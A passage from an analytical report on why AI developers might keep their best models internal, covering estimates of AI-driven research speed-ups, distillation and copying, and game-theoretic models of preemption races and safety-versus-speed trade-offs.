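That model of research is pessimistic because it allows no substitution between people and chips. A researcher with more time might plan better experiments or learn the same thing from a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues use a more flexible model in which a 1% increase in one input raises research output by 1% times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. Quadrupling staff output would then speed up research by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, and six months of exclusive use would add 3.5 months of progress.

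Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how easily labour replaces computing in AI research, and they describe it as inconclusive. They also cite Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A company that already uses so much of its computing for experiments will probably reach the limits of its computing early. Agents need chips as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have started below 1%.

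A lead in research methods also produces a smaller lead in model ability, because models improve partly through better methods and partly through training on more chips. By estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, while the computing used in training grows four to five times a year. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about 42% of the combined progress, so the 1.8-month lead in methods corresponds to about 0.8 months of overall progress. A newer and higher estimate, of tenfold yearly progress in methods, makes it 1.1 months.

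### How much faster does research run?

The developers' figures mostly show increases in activity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Faster coding also made human review a bottleneck, and staff were producing more ideas and tools than the company could follow up.

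In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own gains. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI fully automates research. The value of a hidden model today depends on speed-ups in that intermediate range.

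Tests on single tasks show much larger gains. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold improvement in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold improvement. But the size of the improvement depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training.

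Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude judged the suggestions and preferred Mythos Preview's to the human's 64% of the time. In the same test on 127 moments where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These models are more useful for catching a researcher's mistakes than for replacing a good researcher's judgement.

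OpenAI saw the same kind of limit. It reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power also grew significantly over that period, so agents don't account for all of the increase. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures.

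The overall pace is therefore better evidence than the amount of code. In September 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If the pace means progress in overall ability, and methods account for 42% of that progress, research on methods would have to run about 3.4 times as fast to double it. The finding is evidence against the largest claimed speed-ups, but a developer with a speed-up of 1.3 or 1.6 would also report no doubling.

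Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* similarly concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. If fourfold is a ceiling on what AI did for Anthropic's staff in early 2026, the two calculations above give a speed-up of at most 1.3 to 1.6 for research as a whole. Later models may have raised that speed-up. The evidence is thin in any case. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that outside knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

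### When a lead would feed on itself

The formula (*u* − 1)*T* treats the speed-up *u* as constant. If each hidden model helps build a better one, *u* rises during the period of exclusive use, and the lead grows more than in proportion to *T*. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is more than 1.

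- The return to research is how fast methods improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put it at 1.
- The response of ability to better methods comes from the past relation between computing and scores on Epoch's index. Multiplying the efficiency of training by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points.
- The remaining quantity is how much one extra point on the index raises research effort. They have almost no direct data on this, so they solve for the value it needs.

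Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point must raise research effort by about 15%. The estimate compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes no gain from AI at the start and uses the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's staff survey at the end. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

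The 9% is probably too high, because the survey answer is probably too high and labour is only one part of research. If the overall speed-up was 1.6 instead of 4, the same calculation gives about 3% per point. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing lately, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also expect some accelerations to be temporary, because AI may quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to check, after which progress would stall on the parts where it helps less.

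*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a basic model in which higher productivity can speed up progress without making the process self-amplifying, and a system can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. In a version with several research organisations, sharing improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. A developer that keeps its best AI model to itself therefore protects its lead, but loses the discoveries that rivals would have made with the model and shared. That may be worthwhile for a company that mainly wants to be ahead.

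### Selling a smaller model

A developer can keep its best model for itself and still sell a distilled version. Interview participants also described companies selling deliberately restricted versions to earn money from outside uses while keeping the full abilities to themselves.

Distillation eases the shortage of chips. If the large model needs five times as much computing per answer as the small one, and customers will pay half as much for the small model's answers, each chip brings in 2.5 times as much revenue serving the small model. The company can then move some chips to research without losing revenue.

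Keeping the best model internal also limits what a rival can copy. If the internal model scores 60 on a test and the public one scores 55, a rival that trains on the public model's answers is learning from the weaker model. But another company may sell its own 60-point model and take the customers, so this strategy works best for a developer with a comfortable lead.

Companies have accused rivals of distilling their public models. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to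 that model within 24 hours.

If that account is accurate, a developer starts to lose its exclusive hold on a model's abilities the day after release. But these are accusations from companies that would benefit from tighter restrictions on the competitors they name. The number of exchanges also reflects the effort put into copying, not how much ability the copy gained. A student model takes time to train, and by the time it is ready, the teacher's owner may have a better model.

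Developers have defences against copying other than withholding a model. Anthropic kept selling its models after the campaigns it described, though Claude Fable 5 restricts requests about distillation. Fear of copying came up in only six of the interview transcripts, half as many as the broader worry about helping competitors. A rival that buys access can use the model in its own research and gain from it without copying anything.

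### Why the largest advances may stay secret

In *Little Patents and Big Secrets* (2004), the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao modelled a similar problem, in which an inventor decides how much to reveal about an invention that the law protects only weakly. Revealing more can bring benefits, such as a patent, but also helps a competitor imitate the invention. The competitor doesn't know how good the invention is and judges it by what the inventor reveals.

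In the model in "Little Patents and Big Secrets" (Anton and Yao, 2004), a competitor does not imitate small inventions. It imitates medium-sized ones and risks paying damages, which act as an implicit licence fee. The inventor protects large inventions mainly through secrecy.

A simplified example shows why the size of the potential loss can matter. Suppose revealing an invention brings a benefit of 20, and a court would award the inventor half of any loss from imitation. If imitation would cost the inventor 30, the loss after damages is 15, so revealing is worth it. If imitation would cost 200, the loss after damages is 100, so the inventor is better off keeping the invention secret.

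Some of the reasons for secrecy apply to AI models. Legal protection is weak in practice, since a developer can forbid distillation in its terms of use but will struggle to enforce them against thousands of false accounts abroad. Selling access also reveals knowledge, because rivals can train on the model's answers. But a better model also earns more when released, so secrecy is the better choice for the largest advances only if the loss from helping rivals grows faster than the revenue.

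Stix and colleagues suggest that a developer might keep its best model for itself if the first company to build artificial general intelligence could gain an advantage that nobody else could overcome. Every customer who might help a rival catch up would then be a danger, so companies might release nothing highly capable until they have a "champion". Safe Superintelligence, which describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with a single product, superintelligence, comes closest to adopting this as a business plan. Stix and colleagues infer that it would probably never release the models it builds along the way.

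The argument for keeping the best model in-house depends on whether a lead compounds. At a constant speed-up of 1.3, six months of secrecy gains the developer less than two months, which a well-funded rival could make up. If the speed-up rose with every new model, the same six months might be decisive, and no revenue would compensate for sharing the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* assumes something closer to this when it describes the advantages of automating scarce expertise as "too valuable to forego". So far, the 2026 estimates support the weaker version of the argument, in which the lead does not compound.

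Developers' decisions to keep models in-house have not tracked the size of the advance either. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra, the product of its largest training run, while Anthropic has kept Model 2 in-house, although it was a small improvement on general tests and a larger one only in research. Anthropic also described Mythos Preview at length while restricting it, which told competitors how large the advance was and suggests that Anthropic was not relying on secrecy.

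## What does game theory predict when a rival's move is hidden?

A developer that keeps a strong model in-house has to choose when to release it without knowing how far its rivals have got. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, mostly with firms racing for a patent. Their theory builds on work from 1948 to 1952 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close military ties, where mathematicians analysed when a duellist should fire. A duel is a preemption game, in which a player gains by acting before the rival but has a better chance of success by waiting.

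### The duel

Two duellists walk towards each other, each with one bullet. The walk lasts from time 0 to time 1, and a shot fired at time *t* hits with probability *t*. A duellist scores 1 for hitting the other first, −1 for being hit first, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shots are loud. If a duellist fires first and misses, the other hears it and can safely wait until time 1 to fire. Firing first at time *t* therefore wins with probability *t* and loses with probability 1 − *t*, for an expected score of 2*t* − 1. Letting the other fire first at *t* gives 1 − 2*t*. Each duellist prefers to let the other fire first before *t* = 1/2 and to fire first after it, so both fire at 1/2.

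If both pistols have silencers, a duellist who is still standing doesn't know whether the other has already fired and missed. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Duel* gives an expected score of *x* − (1 − *x*)*y* for a duellist who fires at *x* while the other fires later, at *y*. Always firing at 0.5 is no longer safe, because an opponent who fires at 0.49 scores about 0.24. No other fixed time is safe either. A duellist who always fires at 0.45 loses on average to one who fires at 0.44. A duellist who always fires at 0.40 loses on average to one who waits until time 1, because the early shot misses 60% of the time.

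Since an opponent can exploit any predictable time, each duellist has to choose one at random. Alpern and Howard (2017), in *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*, give a brief proof of the solution. Neither duellist fires before *t* = 1/3, and from then on the time of the shot has the density

*f*(*t*) = 1/(4*t*³), for *t* between 1/3 and 1.

The average firing time is the integral of *t* × *f*(*t*) = 1/(4*t*²) from 1/3 to 1, which is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, the same as in the loud duel. The chance of firing before 1/2 is the integral of *f*(*t*) from 1/3 to 1/2, which is 9/8 − 4/8 = 5/8. The average is still 1/2 because a few shots come very late, with about one in ten after 3/4.

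Against an opponent who plays this way, firing at any time *t* from 1/3 to 1 gives an expected score of zero, and firing earlier gives (3*t* − 1)/2, which is negative. Neither duellist can therefore gain by changing plan.

Silencers therefore spread out the firing times without changing the average. The earlier shot comes at 5/12 on average and the later one at 7/12, whereas in the loud duel both come at 1/2. An observer who looked only at the first shot would wrongly conclude that silencers make duellists fire sooner, or later if they looked only at the last.

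Alpern and Howard point out that the same mathematics describes a research contest. Each entrant secretly chooses how hard a problem to attempt, and whoever solves the hardest one wins. An easy problem is like a late shot, since it is likely to succeed but also likely to lose to a bolder success. Their formulas also cover more than two players. If the players share the prize when everyone fails, the results are:

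| Players | Lowest chance of success anyone accepts | Average chance of success | Chance that everyone fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 4 | 20% | 37% | 16% |
| 6 | 14% | 30% | 12% |

With more rivals, each player acts earlier and with a lower chance of success. Two players wait longer if neither gets anything when both fail, as in most real contests, and their average chance of success rises to 59%.

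A player with several attempts faces a harder problem. *Silent Duels and an Old Paper of Restrepo* (2018) traces the general solution to a 1957 paper by Rodrigo Restrepo and applies it to traders who want to be first to download a daily release of market data. The traders don't know exactly when the data will appear, and the server locks out anyone who requests it too often. AI developers also get several attempts, since they can release a model every few months.

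### Secret progress

In the duel, the players improve on a schedule they both know. Research progress is harder to predict, and a firm can't see how much its rival has made. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) presents a game with both features.

Two firms pay a running cost to do research. Improvements of varying size arrive at random times and add to the value of each firm's innovation. Each firm sees its own improvements but not its rival's. It is assumed to know how much its rival invests, because outsiders can usually see the size of a laboratory and its staff but not its results. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. The firm that patents earns more than it would have if its rival had patented first.

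Hopenhayn and Squintani show that there is an equilibrium in which each firm patents as soon as its innovation is worth more than a threshold, *z*(*t*). The threshold falls over time, so a firm will patent a less valuable innovation later in the race than it would have early on.

The threshold falls because of what each firm infers from the other's silence. The only news a firm has about its rival is that the rival has not patented yet, so the rival's innovation must still be worth less than *z*(*t*). Let *F*(*t*, *y*) be the probability that ordinary research would have produced an innovation worth at most *y* by time *t*. A firm that has seen no patent then believes that its rival's innovation is worth at most *y* with probability

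*F*(*t*, *y*) / *F*(*t*, *z*(*t*)).

A simplified example shows how this belief changes. Suppose a rival makes equal-sized improvements, one every four months on average, and releases its product as soon as it has three. If it has released nothing, it must have zero, one or two.

| If the rival has released nothing | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| It has no improvements | 40% | 12% |
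| It has one | 40% | 35% |
| It has two, and needs one more | 20% | 53% |
| It will release within the next month | 6% | 13% |

The rival is not working any faster after a year, but it has had more time to get close to its threshold. Suppose one more improvement would add 10 to the value of the firm's own release, and losing the race would leave the firm 30 worse off. Waiting another month gains the firm 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 on average. After four months, the expected loss from the risk of losing the race is about 1.7, so the firm should wait. After 12 months, the expected loss is about 3.8, so it should release.

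In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, the rival's threshold also falls. This adds to the risk, because the rival may patent without any new progress once its threshold drops to the value of what it already has.

In a version of the game where both firms can see each other's improvements, they patent sooner than when improvements are hidden. A firm that sees its rival nearing the point of patenting wants to patent just before it does. The rival knows this and wants to move earlier still, so the threshold for patenting collapses at the start instead of falling slowly.

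Suppose the threshold in the secret race starts at 10 and falls to 4. In the public race, the firms must stop by the time their two innovations together are worth more than 8, which is twice the final threshold. If one firm has an innovation worth 6 early on and the other has one worth 3, both would carry on in the secret race but stop at once in the public one. The secret race therefore lasts longer on average and ends with a better innovation.

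Secrecy can also benefit both firms. If a firm's losses don't depend on how good its rival's patent is, both firms patent earlier than they would if they worked as a team. Secrecy makes them less afraid of each other, which brings their timing closer to what a team would choose.

The evidence from patents is suggestive at best. Hopenhayn and Squintani argue that more industrial espionage should make firms patent sooner, which may help explain why patenting has accelerated since the mid-1980s. American law also became friendlier to patent holders at about the same time, and they offer espionage as an additional explanation. In *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016), they acknowledge that no systematic studies have measured how much the fear of preemption matters. However, they fit a related game to the American seed industry of the late 1980s and estimate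 that the socially best research time would have been 43% longer than firms actually took.

### Rivals who may not exist

The belief that a silent rival must be getting close assumes that the rival is in the race. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012), each of two potential competitors enters at a random, secret time. Neither learns that the other exists until the other moves, which ends the game. Bobtcheff and Mariotti find that competitive pressure does not simply rise or fall over time, and that secrecy tends to reduce how much profit the players lose by rushing.

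To see why the pressure can reverse, suppose a rival has a 10% chance of starting a project in each of the next six months and a 40% chance of never starting. If it starts, it releases a product exactly six months later. After three months without a release, the chance that the rival is at work is 30%, and after six it is 60%. After nine months without a release, the chance falls to 30/(30 + 40), or about 43%, because a rival that started in the first three months would have released its product. After a year without a release, it is zero.

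Silence gives an unknown rival more time to appear and make progress, but it is also evidence that there is no rival. This second effect is weak among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which know that the others are training frontier models, so Hopenhayn and Squintani's prediction of growing worry fits them better. The effect is stronger when the possible rival is a company that may not be competing at all, such as a secretive start-up, because years without a product make a serious project less likely.

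### Effort that rivals cannot monitor

A firm's progress and its current effort can both be secret. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when the trailing firm in a race should give up.

In one model, two firms enter a race that isn't profitable for two firms if both stay to the end. Each firm's chance of success grows with its experience, and one firm started slightly earlier. The late starter drops out immediately, however small its disadvantage. Both firms can work out that the leader will reach the break-even point first and never quit after that, so the follower has no reason to spend money chasing it. This result depends on the leader being able to stay ahead, which it can't guarantee if the follower can speed up unnoticed.

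Fudenberg and colleagues then let firms choose their effort in rounds, and each firm sees the other's choice only after the round ends. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step of progress in a round costs 8, and two steps cost 20. The leader needs one more step to finish and the follower needs two. If the leader were sure the follower had quit, it would take one step. But then the follower could take two steps for 20, tie, and have an even chance of winning the 100.

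In equilibrium, both firms randomize. The leader sprints 60% of the time, spending an extra 12 each time to protect itself against effort it can't see. The follower sprints 24% of the time and otherwise drops out. If the firms saw each other's choices sooner, the follower would compete only when it was closer behind. With no delay, any visible lead would make it quit.

Secrecy about effort therefore keeps races going that would otherwise end early, and makes leaders spend more. This is consistent with Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, in which secrecy delays the patent, because a race can both cost more and take longer.

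### Fixed plans and observed adoption

The effect of observing a rival is clearest in the choice of when to adopt a new technology. Waiting makes adoption cheaper, but the first firm to adopt earns more. In 1981, Jennifer Reinganum analysed this choice for firms that commit to adoption dates in advance. In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole let each firm see whether the other had adopted and change its plans in response.

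Suppose each of two firms earns 10 a month while it alone has adopted a technology, 4 a month once both have, and nothing before it adopts. The technology is useful until month 26. Adopting it in month *t* costs (18 − *t*)²/2, which is 128 in month 2, 50 in month 8 and 8 in month 14.

With fixed plans, one firm adopts in month 8 and the other in month 14. After costs, the first earns 58 and the second 40. The second would prefer the first's position but can't get it by adopting in month 7, because its rival will still adopt in month 8. The second firm would then have only one month alone and earn a total profit of 21.5.

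If adoption is visible and one firm adopts in month 7, its rival sees that it can no longer be first and does best by waiting until month 14, when adoption is cheap. The early firm gets seven months alone and earns 57.5, compared with the 40 it would get by coming second. Its rival can reason the same way and adopt in month 6, and so on. The process stops in month 2, where being first has no advantage because it earns 40, the same as being second. The first adoption therefore happens six months earlier.

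A firm rushes to adopt in this game because its rival holds back after seeing it move. If the firm adopts in secret, its rival can't react, so both firms act as if they had fixed their plans in advance. Whoever adopts first should then choose the date when adoption pays for itself.

### A commitment that rivals barely see

A company could still hope that rivals will guess what it is doing. Kyle Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a very small error in what rivals observe can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Suppose a leading company chooses how much to spend on research, and its rival then decides whether to compete directly or take a smaller niche. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the rival's.

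| | Rival takes a niche | Rival competes head-on |
|---|---|---|
| Leader spends heavily | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader spends normally | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the rival sees the leader's spending perfectly, it chooses the niche when the leader spends heavily and competes head-on when the leader spends normally. The leader therefore spends heavily, for a payoff of 5 instead of 4. If the rival sees nothing, the leader is better off spending normally whatever the rival does. The rival knows this and competes head-on, so the leader gets 4.

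If the rival sees a report of the spending that is wrong one time in a hundred, and is certain that the leader will spend heavily, it will dismiss any report of normal spending as an error and still take the niche. But then the leader can spend normally and earn 6, so the rival would be wrong to be certain. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is the one where the leader spends normally and the rival competes head-on, as if the rival could see nothing.

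This conclusion is weaker once the players can randomise. If the report is wrong 10% of the time, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader spends heavily nine times in ten and earns nearly 5. A fairly reliable report can therefore still deter a rival. But in this example, if the report is wrong more than a quarter of the time, heavy spending is never worthwhile, and the leader gets no benefit from moving first.

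### When the decisive move is the hidden one

Hiding a move can also make players hurry. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) models two companies investigating whether a project is worth pursuing, for example whether a self-driving car can work well enough for mass production. Each can pay to learn more, start production or give up, and neither sees what the other learns or does. The company that starts first earns more if the project is good and loses less if it is bad.

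Investigation can produce conclusive good or bad news, and bad news would arrive faster, so a company that hears nothing becomes more optimistic. But the longer it investigates, the more likely it is that its rival has already started production. It therefore investigates for a while and then stops at a random moment. If both companies start out fairly optimistic, they may both decide immediately without investigating, even when investigation is free, because they could lose first place by delaying.

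Bai argues that the companies investigate less because they can't see each other start. In related work by Bobtcheff and others, companies can see each other start but may not see each other give up. A company about to be first is then more cautious, because its rival may have found bad news and quietly quit.

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, a firm can always see whether it has already lost because its rival's patent is public, whereas a company in Bai's game may have lost without knowing it. Firms therefore have a reason to wait when progress is secret, but a reason to hurry when the decisive move is secret.

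### Internal use and release as separate moves

An AI developer makes both kinds of move with the same model. It uses the model in its own research at time *i* and releases it at a later time *r*, or never. Rivals see the release when it happens, but they usually learn *i* only afterwards, if at all. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, the patent corresponds to the release, and the secret improvements correspond to whatever gains the developer's internal models make before the release.

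If the comparison holds, developers release later than they would if they could see each other's best internal models. OpenAI, for example, would be more willing to hold a model back for another month of improvement if it didn't know that Anthropic had an equally strong model nearly ready. The delays in the disclosed cases fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for it, because the safety problems the companies cited would have delayed the releases even without rivals.

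A better test would compare how quickly developers release models when they know what their rivals have in-house and when they don't. Hopenhayn and Squintani's theory predicts that a credible leak about one company's internal model would lead the others to release sooner. A handful of leaks can't settle the question when every developer releases something every few months.

Hidden internal use also can't deter rivals, because they can't spend less, change direction or give up in response to a model they don't know about. While GPT-4 was still internal, for example, OpenAI could benefit from its staff using it, but could not use it to discourage rivals who hadn't heard of it. A developer that wants to discourage its rivals has to reveal something about its progress, which is one possible motive for voluntary disclosure.

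Deterrence may have little value in AI. In the first race that Fudenberg and colleagues model, the follower gives up because there is room for only one firm. Several frontier developers have rapidly growing revenue, so a company that finds itself behind has good reason to keep competing.

The longer a known rival goes without a release, the more a developer should worry about what it has in-house. Suppose two companies have usually released a major model every four months, and one has now been quiet for eight. Its rival can't tell whether training went badly, the model failed its safety tests, or the company is using a strong model for research. Only the last means the company is ahead, but that possibility is enough to make its rival more anxious. In the simplified example above, the risk of a release within a month more than doubled between month 4 and month 12, without any news.

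Bai's argument applies to the start of internal use. If the first company to use a strong model in its own research gains a lasting advantage, rivals can't see the decisive move. A developer would then have reason to start internal use quickly, even if that meant less testing, while taking its time over the release. Mythos Preview fits this pattern, since Anthropic's staff got it after a one-day review while the public waited months for a model of its class. But the review was stricter than Anthropic's usual practice, and a company would test a product for longer than an in-house tool even if it had no competitors.

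Fudenberg and colleagues' game suggests that a company slightly behind can use its models internally to catch up unnoticed, because rivals learn what it has been doing only when it releases a model or publishes a report. With reports every three to six months, it has plenty of time to close a lead of a few weeks. A leader that knows this would spend more on research than its public lead seems to require.

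### Where the games don't fit

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, improvements arrive at the same average rate however good a firm's innovation already is. An AI model that speeds up research breaks this assumption, because using it brings the next improvement sooner. In the example above, the developer should have released after 12 months, because waiting another month would gain it 2.5 and lose it 3.8. If its internal model doubles its research speed, waiting another month gains it 5, so it should keep the model to itself for longer.

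The rival may have sped up as well. If it has been making improvements twice as fast since the start, and still releases when it has three, the chance that it will release within the next month is about 31% after 12 months without a release. The loss from waiting is now 9.2, so the developer should release even though its own research is running at double speed.

| Who works at double speed | Gain from waiting a month | Cost of waiting a month | Best choice after 12 months |
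|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.5 | 3.8 | Release |
| The developer | 5 | 3.8 | Wait |
| Both | 5 | 9.2 | Release |

The right choice depends on how much AI speeds up the rival's research, which the developer can't observe. The developer knows roughly how much its own staff gain from their models, though even that is hard to measure, and it has to guess whether its rivals gain as much. In the original game, each firm knows the other's average speed and has to guess only how lucky the other has been.

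A closer match may be a 1996 study by Matutes and others, which Hopenhayn and Squintani discuss in their later paper. In the study, a firm that has finished some basic research must decide when to disclose it. Secrecy gives the firm a head start in developing applications but delays sales of those it has already developed. This resembles the choice facing a developer that uses a new model to build its next one and earns nothing from customers in the meantime. Matutes and colleagues conclude that firms may disclose basic research later than would be best for society.

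The applications in that study don't improve the basic research itself, whereas a language model can help train its successor. That feedback still seems weak, so the study is a reasonable guide to the present, but it would become a worse one if models sped up research much more.

Internal use can also leak. In a patent race, a firm either patents its innovation or keeps it secret. In AI, partial information comes out through newspaper reports, staff who change jobs, and papers describing results from unreleased models. A rival may know that a strong internal model exists without knowing how good it is or how many people use it. Bagwell's argument suggests that such rumours do little to deter anyone if they are often wrong. They can still make rivals more afraid of losing, so a leak may speed up everyone's releases without benefiting the company it concerns.

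A release does not end the race the way a patent does in the 2011 game. The developer goes on to train another model, and its rivals can learn from the released one. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016) analyse a race with an endless series of stages, where each innovation builds on earlier ones. Firms in that race can disclose too early because they fear preemption, or too late because they don't count the benefit to others.

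Which effect is stronger depends partly on how many firms compete and how likely each is to drop out before the next stage. More competitors strengthen the fear of preemption. A firm that expects to drop out has less reason to disclose, because other firms will benefit from building on its work. There are several leading AI developers and they expect to stay, which points towards early disclosure. But rivals can learn from a released model at once, which gives developers a reason to delay that the game only partly captures.

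Staying in the race also lets a developer use hidden models repeatedly, whereas a duellist has only one bullet. The developer can use one unreleased model to build another, release neither, and sell a smaller model distilled from either. Selling a distilled model weakens the assumption that a release reveals what the developer has. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's game, a patent discloses the whole innovation, so the rival learns how far the winner had got. After the release of a distilled model, rivals know only that the developer has a model at least as good.

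## Does hiding capability make a race more dangerous?

A developer that fears losing a race may cut short its safety tests, or give a model wide permissions before anyone has checked how it behaves. How far it goes depends partly on how advanced it thinks its rivals are, so hiding models can affect how careful developers are as well as the timing of their releases. Researchers who have modelled this disagree. In some of their models, secrecy makes a race safer because rivals who are nearly level don't find out. In others, it makes a race more dangerous because a leader doesn't know that it could slow down without losing its lead, or because nobody can check whether the others are showing restraint.

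### Trading safety for speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, modelled two states racing to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster, such as a biological weapon or an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a research capability *x*, which it can't change during the race. It then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs speed, so the state's performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state wins with probability

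*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

Here *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the lead. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning when *m* is 4 and a 69% chance when *m* is 8. If *m* is extremely large, any lead wins.

The winner then uses the technology. With probability *s* it works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A state scores 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *η* if its rival wins safely. The term *η* is called enmity. At *η* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The first state's expected score is

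*s*₁*P* + (1 − *η*)*s*₂(1 − *P*).

Suppose the first state raises its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. It gains *εP*, because a victory is now more likely to end well. But its chance of winning falls by *εmP*(1 − *P*), and each lost victory costs it *s*₁ − (1 − *η*)*s*₂. At the best choice the gain equals the cost, so

1 = *m*(1 − *P*)[*s*₁ − (1 − *η*)*s*₂].

This equation has no simple general solution, but two rivals who know they are equal are an easy case to derive from it. They choose the same safety and each wins half the time, which gives

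*s* = min(1, 2/(*mη*)).

When enmity is at its maximum of 1, equal rivals take every precaution as long as *m* is 2 or less. They choose a safety of 0.5 when *m* is 4, which makes the chance of disaster 50%, and 0.25 when *m* is 8, which makes it 75%. Neither state wants a disaster, and neither ends up with a better chance of winning.

The next table, also derived from the paper's payoffs, applies the same equation to the case where both sides know that one is ahead. It sets *m* at 8 and *η* at 1.

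| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 65% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 76% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 86% | 19% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 88% | 11% |

Once its advantage reaches about 1.1, the leader chooses full safety. The remaining danger comes from the follower, which takes almost no safety precautions and occasionally wins by luck. But only about 6% of pairs would be that far apart in the paper's main simulation, which draws each state's capability at random between 0 and 1.44.

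### What each side knows

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which each state knows neither side's capability, only its own (the private case), or both (the public case). They find that the race is always at least as safe when states know neither capability as when they know only their own. This result has little practical use for AI, since a developer can test its own models.

Comparing private with public information comes closer to the choice between hiding a model and revealing it. When information is public, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below. At *m* = 6, a state that gives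 up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning against an equal rival from 50% to 65%.

Lower decisiveness improves safety most when rivals know they are equal. At an enmity of 0.9, their safety doubles from 0.28 to 0.56 as decisiveness (*m*) falls from 8 to 4. When capability is private, the danger comes mainly from states that know they are weak and suspect their rival is stronger. These states also become more careful as decisiveness falls, but more slowly.

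According to the paper, hiding capability makes a highly decisive race safer and a less decisive one more dangerous. Both results are averages over many possible pairs of rivals.

### Why an earlier model blamed information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They find that the danger is greater when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. They call this an information hazard, meaning a case where people would be better off not knowing something.

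Their payoffs are the same, but they assume that the team with the best performance always wins, which amounts to infinite decisiveness. Suppose both teams know that one is ahead by Δ and that the leader has chosen safety *s*. The follower can win by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ, which would give it a score of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it scores (1 − *η*)*s*. It stops chasing when these are equal, so the leader can safely choose

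*s* = Δ/*η*,

or full safety if Δ is larger than *η*. A team that knows only its own capability *x* instead chooses *x*/(1 + *η*) in a race between two teams, again up to a maximum of 1.

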